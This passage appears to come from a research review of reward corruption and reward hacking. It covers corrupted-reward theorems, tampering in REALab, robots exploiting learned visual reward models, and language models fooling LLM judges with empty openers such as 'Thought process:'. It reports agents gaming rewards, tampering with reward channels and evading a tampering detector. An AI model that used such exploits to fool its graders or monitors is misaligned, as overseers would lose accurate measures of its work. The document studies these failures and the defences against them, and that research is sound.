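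$$P(h_1,\dots,h_m\mid \dot R,C)=P(h_1,\dots,h_m\mid \dot R^-,C^-).$$

The probability of a record depends on the policy, the transition function and the observed rewards, which are all the same in both worlds. The records therefore give no evidence about which world is the real one, however many environments the test uses, and even if the engineer picks each new environment after studying the earlier results. The regret bound also extends to multiple environments. In each environment, the policy's regrets in the two worlds add up to that environment's $M-m$, so in one of the worlds its total regret is at least half the sum of these differences.

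New objects and layouts can also add new states, but this doesn't change the result, because one can combine the states of all the environments into a single set and reverse the reward in every state. The agent in this model also sees exactly which state it is in. An engineer who looks only at the scores from each environment has less information.

A new camera changes the corruption function, but it helps separate true from corrupted reward only if someone knows something about its errors, for instance that it shows depth correctly. If its errors could take any form, then for each world there is still another with the same observations and a different true reward.

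### An agent that allows for corruption can still fail

An agent might do better if it knew that rewards could be corrupt and that corruption was rare. Everitt and colleagues examine this under generous assumptions: only a few states can be corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are common. They compare an agent that maximizes expected observed reward with one that assigns probabilities to the possible worlds, updates them by Bayes' rule and maximizes expected true reward.

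Their Theorem 16 shows that both can fail almost completely. With $n$ states at risk of corruption, of which as few as two are actually corrupt, the average regret per step can approach $1-1/n$.

Suppose six states have observed rewards of 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1, and the agent concludes after exploring that state 6 is probably the best. In another possible world, the observed rewards are the same, but state 6 is really worth 1/6 and state 1 is worth 1. The agent stays in state 6 in that world too, and misses 5/6 of a unit of reward at every step. If its starting probabilities led it to prefer some other state, there would be a similar world in which that state was a bad choice.

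This is a worst case, and an agent with sensible starting probabilities may rarely encounter it. But if it does, further exploration would never correct the mistake, so the agent's success depends on what it assumed at the start.

Everitt and colleagues also show that choosing at random can limit the damage without any new information. Their quantilizing agent picks a random state from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. Under the same generous assumptions, if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, its average regret is at most about 0.06. The agent never learns which states are corrupt, and the bound becomes weak if many of the high-scoring states are.

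### Observing a reward from another state

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so the robot's only evidence about showering comes from a sensor that the shower has broken. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which an agent in state $s$ can also receive a reading $\hat R_s(s')$ of the reward in another state $s'$. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good idea.

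They assume that at most $q$ states are corrupt. A corrupt state can distort any reading the agent takes there, including readings about other states. Readings taken in non-corrupt states are correct, though some may be missing.

In the two-state example, each true reward is 0 or 1 and at most one state is corrupt. Each pair below gives the rewards of states 1 and 2, with a dash for a missing reading.

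| Type of feedback | Readings from state 1 | Readings from state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | (0, –) | (–, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, both states give the same pair of rewards. If that pair were wrong, both states would have to be corrupt, which the assumption excludes. With ordinary feedback, either reading could be wrong, but not both, so the agent can exclude only (1, 0).

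Two observers are enough in this example because they agree. If one reported 0 for a state and the other reported 1, the agent could not tell which to believe. By Theorem 19, the agent can learn the true reward of every state, whatever the readings are, if it can observe each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states.

For $q=1$, the agent needs at least three observers. At most one is wrong, so at least two give the correct value and outvote it. For $q=2$, the agent needs five, because two could be wrong and the other three would still form a majority. A single observer known to be safe can replace the vote.

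The theorem guarantees that some exploration policy learns all the true rewards in a finite, though possibly very long, expected time. With 10 states, 4 actions and at most 5 expected steps between any two states, the bound in the proof is about 21 billion steps. Theorem 20 shows that, under the same conditions, the average regret of the agent that maximizes expected true reward falls to zero over time. Without the additional feedback, this kind of agent could fail almost completely, as Theorem 16 shows.

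An agent must also interpret the feedback correctly. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, tested this with language models in a game based on the twin worlds. One of two buttons earns a point, and a scorekeeper reports the results. After four rounds, either the buttons swap or the scorekeeper starts reporting the opposite of every result, and both changes produce the same reports. Nik Khah then added one verified result, which is enough to tell the two changes apart because, under the rules, a scorekeeper who starts misreporting never stops.

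Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, identified every false scorekeeper, but it also labeled honest ones false 38% of the time when nothing had changed and 58% of the time when the buttons had swapped. When the prompt stated what had happened, it made no errors in the first case and some in the second. The models had to reply with one letter and no written reasoning, so newer models that reason first may do better.

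### Observers that share a flaw

Theorem 19 applies only if $q$ is small compared with the number of observers. Suppose three cameras watch the gripper from OpenAI's experiment, and all three have a defect that makes covering an object look like holding it. All three readings are wrong, so $q$ is 3 and the theorem requires seven observers. Adding four more cameras with the same defect would raise $q$ to 7 and the requirement to fifteen, and no number of such cameras would satisfy the condition.

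The same problem appears if errors are random. If each of three observers is independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. With eleven observers, that falls to 0.03%. But if there is also a 5% chance of a flaw that makes them all wrong together, the majority is wrong at least 5% of the time, however many observers there are.

Everitt and colleagues concede that, without further assumptions, an agent with decoupled feedback cannot distinguish a world with no corrupt states from one in which every state is corrupt "in a consistent manner". Their bound on $q$ suits sensor faults that depend on where the agent is, such as the one in the shower, but they suggest that a supervisor's mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions. An invariance test with a shared grader is closer to the supervisor case, because the grader's misjudgments recur in every environment.

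*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for methods that compare several scores of the same answer. In one of its experiments, a reward model scores a language model's answer in two encodings, and a large difference between the scores suggests that the answer exploits one of the encodings. But if an attack adds the same amount to every score, the differences do not change. Any test that uses only the differences then has a false-alarm rate and a miss rate that add up to at least 1, which is no better than guessing.

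A few reliable checks can help more than many unreliable evaluators. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) simulates evaluators who are accurate on some questions and biased on others. Its algorithm occasionally receives a check against the truth and uses these checks to learn when to trust each evaluator. It found the right choices even when 80% of the evaluators were adversarial, while methods that took the mean or median of the evaluators' scores failed. The checks serve the same purpose as the safe state in Theorem 19.

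### Decoupled approval in REALab

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents a simulated 3D world in which an agent can physically interfere with its own reward. The simulator stores the reward as the distance between two blocks, and an agent that pushes one of them changes the number the learning algorithm reads. The researchers can still see the true reward, so they can measure both tampering and real performance.

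*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tests a form of decoupled feedback in this world. The agents learn from approval, a rating of how good an action's long-term consequences should be. Because the rating already covers the future, the agent maximizes the approval of each action separately and does not plan for later ratings.

In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks for approval of the other, called the query. It learns only from the rating the query receives. Suppose the correct rating is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but carrying out tampering adds 10 to the next rating. If the agent asked about the action it had just carried out, working would receive 1 and tampering 10. Now suppose the agent draws the two actions separately, with working and tampering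 equally likely. It carries out tampering half the time, which raises the average rating of either query by 5. Working then averages 6 and tampering 5, so the agent learns to work.

The general proof follows the same idea. Write $\delta(s,k)$ for the correct approval of query $k$, and $c_{s'}$ for the amount that tampering adds in the next state $s'$. For a policy $\pi_\theta$, the expected learning update is

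$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big].$$

The amount that tampering adds to the rating drops out because it depends on the action carried out, which is independent of the query, and because the gradient term averages to zero. This holds only if tampering adds the same amount to every query's rating.

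In the main task, the agents collected small apples worth 1 each and could unlock a door to reach a large apple worth 10. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. They tried approval with policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, and with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action.

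| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained directly on the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

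The agent trained on the true reward had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is a reasonable baseline for accidental disturbance. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that baseline. Most of the improvement over ordinary learning came with the switch to approval, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering.

The tampering detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on an agent left out of its training data. But when Uesato and colleagues used it to penalize an agent during training, the agent learned to alternate between the blocks and move each a little at a time. It tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

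These results depend on accurate approval, which came from a network trained with access to the true rewards. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about tampering is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which specifically raise their own ratings. If evaluators judged the gripper's proposed actions from the same misleading video, they would overrate covering the object whenever the agent asked about it. Decoupling would not correct that error, because the approval would be wrong.

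### Later experiments

Newer testbeds also let researchers study agents that can corrupt their own evaluation. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) adds false bonuses to simulated walking robots, modeled on faults such as a motion sensor that saturates on hard impacts. It reports true performance and observed return separately. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a language model can alter the environment that evaluates its answers. The paper does not present this access as typical of real coding systems, where restricting permissions would usually be the simpler fix.

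Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small language models that graded their own answers. When the grade was the reward, the models' grades for their summaries exceeded their measured accuracy by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the models still graded themselves but the reward came from an external measure, the gap was about 0.55, so removing their control of the reward reduced the inflation but left considerable overconfidence. The external measure was ROUGE, which compares a summary's wording with that of a reference text, so a flaw in ROUGE could still have affected training.

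Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed the approval approach further in *MONA*. Their method rewards each action for how useful an overseer expects it to be, without considering its observed consequences. One of their tests is a small grid world where the agent should score with one block but can earn more by covering a camera and then scoring twice. Because the method gives no credit for later rewards, covering the camera doesn't benefit the agent unless the overseer approves of it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has no incentive to influence later rewards, but note that it can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

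*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that ordinary training produced reward hacking in 91.5% of cases and MONA produced none. Heath then replaced the ideal overseer with learned ones. The best of these also produced no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the ideal overseer. That agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it may not have learned enough to do the task or to exploit the overseer.

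## Robot experiments with learned visual rewards

Many of the experiments described so far used environments that researchers had designed to let an agent corrupt its own reward. Robots that learn from camera images can have the same problem in ordinary tasks, because a learned model often has to determine from the images whether the robot succeeded. If engineers use the same model in simulation and on the physical robot, the same flaw can cause errors in both.

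### Policies that fool a success classifier

The simplest learned reward is a success classifier. An engineer collects images of successes and failures and trains a neural network to tell them apart. The robot's reward is the logarithm of the probability of success that the network assigns to the current image. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) describe a known weakness of this method. The policy can reach states unlike any in the classifier's training images, and the classifier may wrongly label them as successes. The team gave a physical robot arm three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box and putting a book on a shelf. With an ordinary classifier as the reward, the trained policies failed in all ten trials of every task.

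Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, had already proposed a remedy, VICE, which retrains the classifier as the policy learns. The engineer provides only examples of success. The algorithm runs the current policy, trains the classifier to tell the resulting states from the examples, updates the policy and repeats. If the policy finds a state that the classifier mistakes for a success, that state becomes an example of failure in the next round. In one simulated task, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a point 3 m away. On average, policies trained with a fixed classifier ended about 2.7 m from the goal, and those trained with VICE ended about 0.6 m away.

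Singh and colleagues added human labels to VICE. At regular intervals, the software selected the recent image that the classifier rated most likely to show a success, and a person labeled it as a success or a failure. With 25 to 75 of these labels per task, the combined method succeeded in every trial of all three tasks. VICE alone draped the cloth in every trial and placed the book in 60% of trials, but never got the mug onto the coaster.

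Both remedies help when the images contain enough information to recognize a failure but the classifier has not yet learned to use it. They would probably not have stopped OpenAI's gripper from covering the object. VICE treats everything the policy does as a failure, including its real successes. The classifier cannot reject those successes without also rejecting the engineer's examples, because they look alike. The same is true of a failure that looks like a success on camera, and a person labeling the same image may also mistake it for a success.

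Newer models still have the same basic weakness. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) used a general vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to judge whether a simulated arm had completed a nut-assembly task. The model often classified the task as complete too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the nut. During training, the reward from the model rose but the policy never completed the task, which anyone measuring true success would have noticed immediately.

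### Two general-purpose reward models

Engineers must build a new success classifier for each task. General-purpose reward models avoid this by scoring a video against a written instruction. In *ROBOREWARD*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to rate a robot's attempt from 1, for no progress, to 5, for completion. Most robot datasets contain few failures, so the team created some by keeping a video and changing its instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a failure when paired with an instruction to clean the pot. The team also cut videos short to show unfinished attempts.

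On a physical arm, training with the larger model, RoboReward-8B, raised the success rate at opening a drawer from 10% to 80%. Training with a person's ratings instead raised it to 90%. In simulation, reward models that were more accurate on held-out videos tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Lee and colleagues concluded that this accuracy is a good guide to how well a reward model will work in training.

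In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained another such model on more than a million recordings of robots and people. Robometer estimates progress and the probability of success at each frame. Some of its training videos were paired with the instruction for a different task, and the correct progress for those pairs was zero.

The team then compared Robometer with the smaller RoboReward model on a physical Franka arm, which practiced moving a bowl from a dish rack to a cluttered table for about 40 minutes. RoboReward often gave full marks when the arm had moved some other object. The table shows how often each model reported success during training and how often the trained policy succeeded in 20 trials. Before training, the success rate was 20%.

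| Reward model | Correct reports of success | False reports of success | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-4B | 6 | 45 | 55% |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 | 85% |

In a second task, the arm had to put corn in a pot and then cover the pot with a lid. RoboReward often gave full marks when the corn landed near the pot, and the policy trained on its scores often dropped the corn into the dish rack. The success rate stayed at 20% with RoboReward's scores and rose to 70% with Robometer's. Both tests ran on real hardware, and Robometer seemed to have largely overcome RoboReward's problem in each.

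### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that Robometer also rewards robots for acting on the wrong object. In their main task, a simulated arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the arm pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and does not complete the task. The simulator records how far each drawer moves, so the team could measure these outcomes without a reward model.

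The starting policy had learned from demonstrations. In each training run, a copy of it practiced for 5,040 episodes. After each episode, Robometer received the instruction and eight video frames, and its estimated probability of success at the last frame became the reward. Other copies trained on the true reward, with the same task, layout and learning algorithm. The true reward was the distance the middle drawer had opened divided by 54 mm, capped at 1.

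Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table gives the average change after training, in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True reward | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-object failures rose in all five Robometer runs, by 9.2 to 13.5 points. In the five runs with the true reward, the change ranged from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 4.1. Policies trained on the two rewards ended up about equally far from the starting policy, so the amount the policies changed does not explain the difference in failures.

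This failure is harder to notice than the one in the nut-assembly task, where true success stayed at zero. Here true success rose by ten points, so an engineer tracking it might reasonably conclude that Robometer was working.

Luo and colleagues saw the same pattern with a second starting policy and a different drawer layout. They compared each test episode before and after Robometer training. Across five training runs, 302 episodes that had failed for a reason other than choosing the wrong object became successes, and another 189 such episodes became wrong-object failures.

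### The move to a physical robot

The team then ran the policies on a physical Franka arm without further training. The cabinet and cameras matched the simulation. For each reward, three policies trained on it made 40 attempts each, and the starting policy made 120.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
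| Trained on the true reward | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained groups differ by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 25 points. The 6.7-point rise in success after Robometer training is less certain because its interval, plus or minus 9.2 points, includes zero.

The Robometer policies could easily pass a sim-to-real check. If an engineer measures how far the middle drawer opens on the physical robot, the success rate is higher than before training, just as in simulation. If the engineer has Robometer score the robot's videos instead, the policies look even better. Luo and colleagues used Robometer to score the starting policy's 120 physical attempts, and the average score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.01 for other failures.

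As a rough estimate, if these averages stayed the same after training, the engineer would see the Robometer policies average about 0.21 on the physical robot, compared with 0.13 for the policies trained on the true reward and 0.10 before training. The Robometer policies would therefore appear to be the best of the three, but about two-thirds of their score would come from opening the wrong drawer.

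Opening the upper drawer is a shared-channel exploit because Robometer makes the same mistake with simulated and real images. However, only the drawer task was tested on a real robot, in a scene built to match the simulation, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how often such exploits transfer.

### Why success and failure can rise together

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard model of training, in which the policy gains reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting policy and $r$ the reward for a complete attempt. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

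$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The KL term, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new policy's mix of attempts differs from the old one. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best possible policy gives an attempt $\tau$ the probability

$$\pi_\beta(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

This formula is called an exponential tilt. It multiplies the old probability of each attempt by a factor that grows with the attempt's reward, then rescales the results so they add up to one. If the penalty is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1+r/\beta$, and the probability of a type of outcome $c$ becomes approximately

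$$p_\beta(c)\approx p_0(c)\left(1+\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]}{\beta}\right).$$

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average for all the attempts it competes with. In the drawer task, an attempt on the wrong drawer can replace any other attempt, so these attempts become more common if their average reward is higher than the overall average.

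In simulation, Robometer gave the starting policy's successes an average score of 0.64 and its wrong-object failures 0.61. The average for all attempts was only 0.32, because most made little progress. Training therefore made both successes and wrong-object failures more common, and other failures less common. If every attempt received the average score for its type and $\beta$ were 1, the exact formula would raise successes from 17% to 23% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 18%, and lower other failures from 69% to 58%.

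The starting policy already opened the wrong drawer in 14% of its attempts, and training made this mistake more frequent because Robometer rewarded it highly. This can happen without Robometer scoring the wrong drawer above the right one, and without the policy having any aim to deceive or any representation of the reward model.

With stronger optimization, the highest-scoring attempts matter most. In a separate set of experiments, the team used a fixed policy that turns random noise into movements, and training only adjusted how often it used each of 24 fixed noise inputs. In two of these runs, wrong-object failures rose from 8 and 14 out of 64 attempts to 54 and 53. Successes fell from 12 and 10 to 4 in each run, so a check of true success would have caught the problem in these runs.

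Another common check is whether the reward model separates successes from failures. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, but this fell to 0.539 when successes were compared only with wrong-object failures.

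The overall figure hides the weakness because it is a weighted average. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, which Robometer separated from successes with an AUROC of 0.914. The calculation is

$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539+\frac{352}{424}\times 0.914\approx 0.850 .$$

This qualifies the advice from Lee and colleagues to judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out videos. A model can score most failures correctly and still give the wrong score to the type that training will make more common.

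### Recognizing the task but not the object

To find out what determined Robometer's scores, Luo and colleagues rescored the same drawer videos with different instructions. With an instruction to pick up a cup, the average scores fell below 0.02. With an instruction to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while attempts that had pulled the top drawer, which were wrong-object failures under the original instruction, averaged 0.60. Robometer's scores depended on the type of task but hardly at all on which drawer the instruction named, and RoboReward-8B's scores had the same flaw.

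This may explain why Robometer did so well in the bowl test. That instruction named a type of object, while the drawer instruction required picking out one of several objects of the same type. Robometer's training paired videos with instructions for other tasks, which probably gives more practice at telling types of object apart than at telling apart objects of the same type. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which a robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

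The team also tested the rule that Liang and colleagues had used with the bowl, which counts an attempt as successful if Robometer's probability of success exceeds 0.6. The rule gave no false reports with the bowl, but in drawer attempts from the noise-selection experiments it accepted 73% of the real successes and 89% of the wrong-object failures. The bowl results were a poor guide to how Robometer would judge drawers, even though they came from a physical robot. Training on a reward built from the full method of Liang and colleagues, which combines this rule with progress scores, raised wrong-object failures by 11.1 points.

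### Predictions made before training

The tilt formula uses only the starting policy's attempts and their scores, so it can predict the effect of training in advance. Luo and colleagues tested this on a second simulated task, where the arm must put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube sits nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy took the place of stacking the target, and the relevant comparison was between the scores of those two outcomes.

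When the decoy was almost the same red as the target, Robometer gave the following average scores.

| Cube on the block | Taken from the first position | Taken from the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Bright red target | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Position affected the score more than the choice of cube did. With the target in the first position and the decoy in the second, stacking the decoy scored 0.67 and stacking the target scored 0.55, so the team predicted that training would favor the decoy. Training on Robometer's scores then raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts, while training on the true reward eliminated them. With the cubes swapped, the team predicted the opposite, and training on Robometer's scores reduced decoy stacks from 18% to zero.

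In a third arrangement, the target stayed in the first position, but the decoy was near-red in some episodes and blue in others. Robometer gave low scores for stacking the blue cube. Because the policy mostly chose the same position with either decoy, the team predicted that it would learn to take the target from the first position. Decoy stacks again fell from 18% to zero.

This result supports the objection that varied environments can stop an exploit. Adding a blue decoy kept the policy from learning to stack the near-red decoy, even though Robometer's flaw remained. But this worked because the blue decoy changed which position earned more reward.

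The team tested each policy only in the cube arrangement it had trained in. Swapping the cubes after training could make the exploit look like a solution. A policy that had learned to take the cube in the second position might keep doing so after a swap. It would then stack the correct cube, and both Robometer and the true reward would count a success.

Engineers can also compare average scores as a check before training. They run the starting policy, label the outcome of each attempt and score the attempts with the reward model. It is a warning sign if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they would replace. The check took between 120 and 512 attempts in the experiments, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It gave the right answer in all nine cases that Luo and colleagues examined, and they made seven of those predictions before training. However, engineers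 have to define a type of failure before they can label it, so the check gives no warning about types that nobody has thought of.

### Putting the other objects back

Once the check has found a problem, the reward has to change. Luo and colleagues trained a separate classifier on outcomes labeled by the simulator. Using it as the reward raised success without increasing wrong-object failures. They also found a fix that needs no labels.

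After each simulated attempt, the software restores the saved state for each of the eight video frames, returns every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position, and renders the frame again. The robot and the named object stay where they were. Robometer then scores the new frames with the original instruction. If the arm moved only the upper drawer, no drawer moves in the new frames.

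For the starting policy's attempts, this reduced the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Successes still averaged 0.61. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same changes as training on the true reward produced. On the physical robot, the resulting policies succeeded in 18.3% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 10.8%. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had favored the decoy, success rose from 19% to 82%, and there were no more decoy stacks.

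The repair changes the reward channel but not the robot's surroundings during the attempt. It needs a simulator that can restore and edit a scene, but only for training, so the finished policy can run on an ordinary robot. It targets one type of flaw and would not have caught the gripper that covered an object, because that trick depended on the arm's position, which the software leaves unchanged.

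To test whether moving the objects back mattered, the team rendered the frames again without moving anything. Rendering again did not help by itself. Three stacking runs ended with 91, 88 and 47 decoy stacks in 128 attempts, up from 26 before training. In the drawer task, wrong-object failures rose from 72 to 133 out of 512.

Two simpler repairs also failed. One took Robometer's score for the correct instruction and subtracted its score for an instruction naming the upper drawer. Attempts that opened the middle drawer had scored higher when the instruction named the upper one, so the subtraction penalized real successes. The resulting score ranked a wrong-object failure above a success about 81% of the time.

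The other rule gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. This also penalized real successes, because the arm often nudges a neighboring drawer while opening the right one, as it did in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes. Training with this rule reduced wrong-object failures from 72 to 29 out of 512 attempts, but also cut successes from 88 to 25.

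## Experiments with automated graders of text and code

Robometer made the same mistake with a simulated cabinet and a real one because one model scored both. Similarly, when language models learn to answer questions or write programs, each question or programming problem is an environment, and a single grader usually scores all the answers.

### One judge for thousands of questions

To train a model on science or mathematics questions, the training code must check whether each answer is right. A simple rule can compare the answer with a stored one, but it often rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form. An LLM judge, a large language model that grades another model's answers, handles such differences better. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, using VerifyBench, a public set of answers with human grades. A rule-based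 checker was right 67% of the time, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 94% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues describe such a judge as a function

$$J(q,a^*,o)\rightarrow\{\text{YES},\text{NO}\},$$

where $q$ is the question, $a^*$ the reference answer and $o$ the policy's response. The code inserts these three texts into a standard set of instructions and sends the result to the judge. If the judge replies YES, the response earns a reward of 1. If it replies NO, the reward is 0.

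*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju et al., 2026) notes that the judge's parameters stay fixed while it grades and that its instructions specify what to evaluate. One model can therefore grade thousands of questions, with only the three inserted texts changing. If it tends to accept a certain kind of empty response, it may do so on any question.

### A training run that collapsed

Zhao and colleagues found such a flaw when one of their training runs went wrong. They were training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). When the team gave the trained model 5,000 other questions, it answered 94% of them with only "Thought process:" and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of the responses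 correct.

Those 5,000 questions amounted to an invariance test, and the exploit passed it. Someone who saw only the judge's verdicts would have thought the model could answer nine out of ten unfamiliar questions, although reading a few responses would have shown that it answered none.

To find out how common the flaw was, the team chose ten responses with no content. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and six were openers such as "Solution", some in other languages. The team paired each response with every question in five benchmarks and sent the pairs to a dozen judges, including two it had trained to resist the trick. Since none of the responses answered anything, every YES was a false positive. The table shows the percentage of questions on which five of the judges accepted "Thought process:". The first two benchmarks cover many subjects, and the other three contain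 mathematics problems, from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to competition level (AIME).

| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0 | 68.3 | 90.9 | 87.8 | 82.3 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 73.0 | 76.1 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 28.9 | 21.2 | 21.1 | 22.3 | 1.5 |
| GPT-o1 | 3.4 | 10.8 | 34.0 | 10.8 | 1.4 |
| Claude 4 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 23.8 | 34.4 |

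### Changing the questions or changing the judge

When Qwen2.5-72B or LLaMA3-70B is the judge, the exploit still works on at least two-thirds of the questions in a new benchmark. Changing the judge can expose it immediately. On the multi-subject set, Qwen2.5-72B would accept about 67% of responses that use the exploit, GPT-4o about 29%, and Claude 4 at most 1%.

The contrast has exceptions. Replacing Qwen2.5-72B with LLaMA3-70B would not reveal the flaw, because both models have it. Some judges also vary a good deal from one question set to another. Claude 4 almost never accepted "Thought process:" on the multi-subject set but did so on about a third of the AIME problems, and it accepted a blank space on 58% of the MATH problems. An engineer who tested Claude 4 only on the multi-subject set would have overestimated how often it rejected such responses.

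A judge's agreement with human graders on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether it would accept empty responses. Zhao and colleagues measured this agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.88 and GPT-4o scored 0.90, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty responses far more often.

Larger judges were not always more reliable. Among the Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters combined good agreement with fairly few false positives, but the false positive rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge tends to solve the question itself and then to output YES because its own solution matches the reference answer, without properly checking the response. They had noticed Claude 4 occasionally doing this, but they present the explanation as a hypothesis.

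### Repairs to the judge

The most effective fix was to train the judge on similar failures. Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 graded answers and added 20,000 first sentences cut from longer solutions, all labeled NO. These sentences typically announce a method without giving an answer. None of the ten test responses was among them. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the combined set accepted the ten responses 0.1% of the time on average, and no more than 2.9% of the time for any response on any benchmark. Its agreement with human graders was 0.90, so it had not simply learned to reject more answers.

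Much of this improvement came from the original 160,000 examples. Training on them alone reduced the judge's average false-positive rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The extra sentences mattered more for the worst-case rate, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

Two other changes needed no training. One removed the question from the judge's instructions, leaving only the response and the reference answer. In the other, the judge reasoned step by step, and the majority of five sampled verdicts was used. The table shows their effect on Qwen2.5-72B, as the average percentage of false positives over the ten responses.

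| Benchmark | Standard instructions | Question removed | Step-by-step reasoning and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject | 51.4 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 50.1 | 34.5 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 0.0 | 95.5 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 2.8 | 81.0 |
| AIME | 54.0 | 0.0 | 38.1 |

Removing the question nearly eliminated the false positives in mathematics, which fits the idea that the judge had been solving the problem itself. Removing it helped much less on NaturalReasoning. Zhao and colleagues advise caution with open-ended questions, because a judge may need the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

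Step-by-step reasoning with voting gave mixed results. For the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the average rate on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%. The team tested the two techniques only in combination, so their separate effects are unknown. Voting alone should help only when the judge is wrong less than half the time. If each of five independent verdicts accepts an empty response with probability 0.7, the majority accepts it with probability 0.84.

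### Where the weakness stands in 2026

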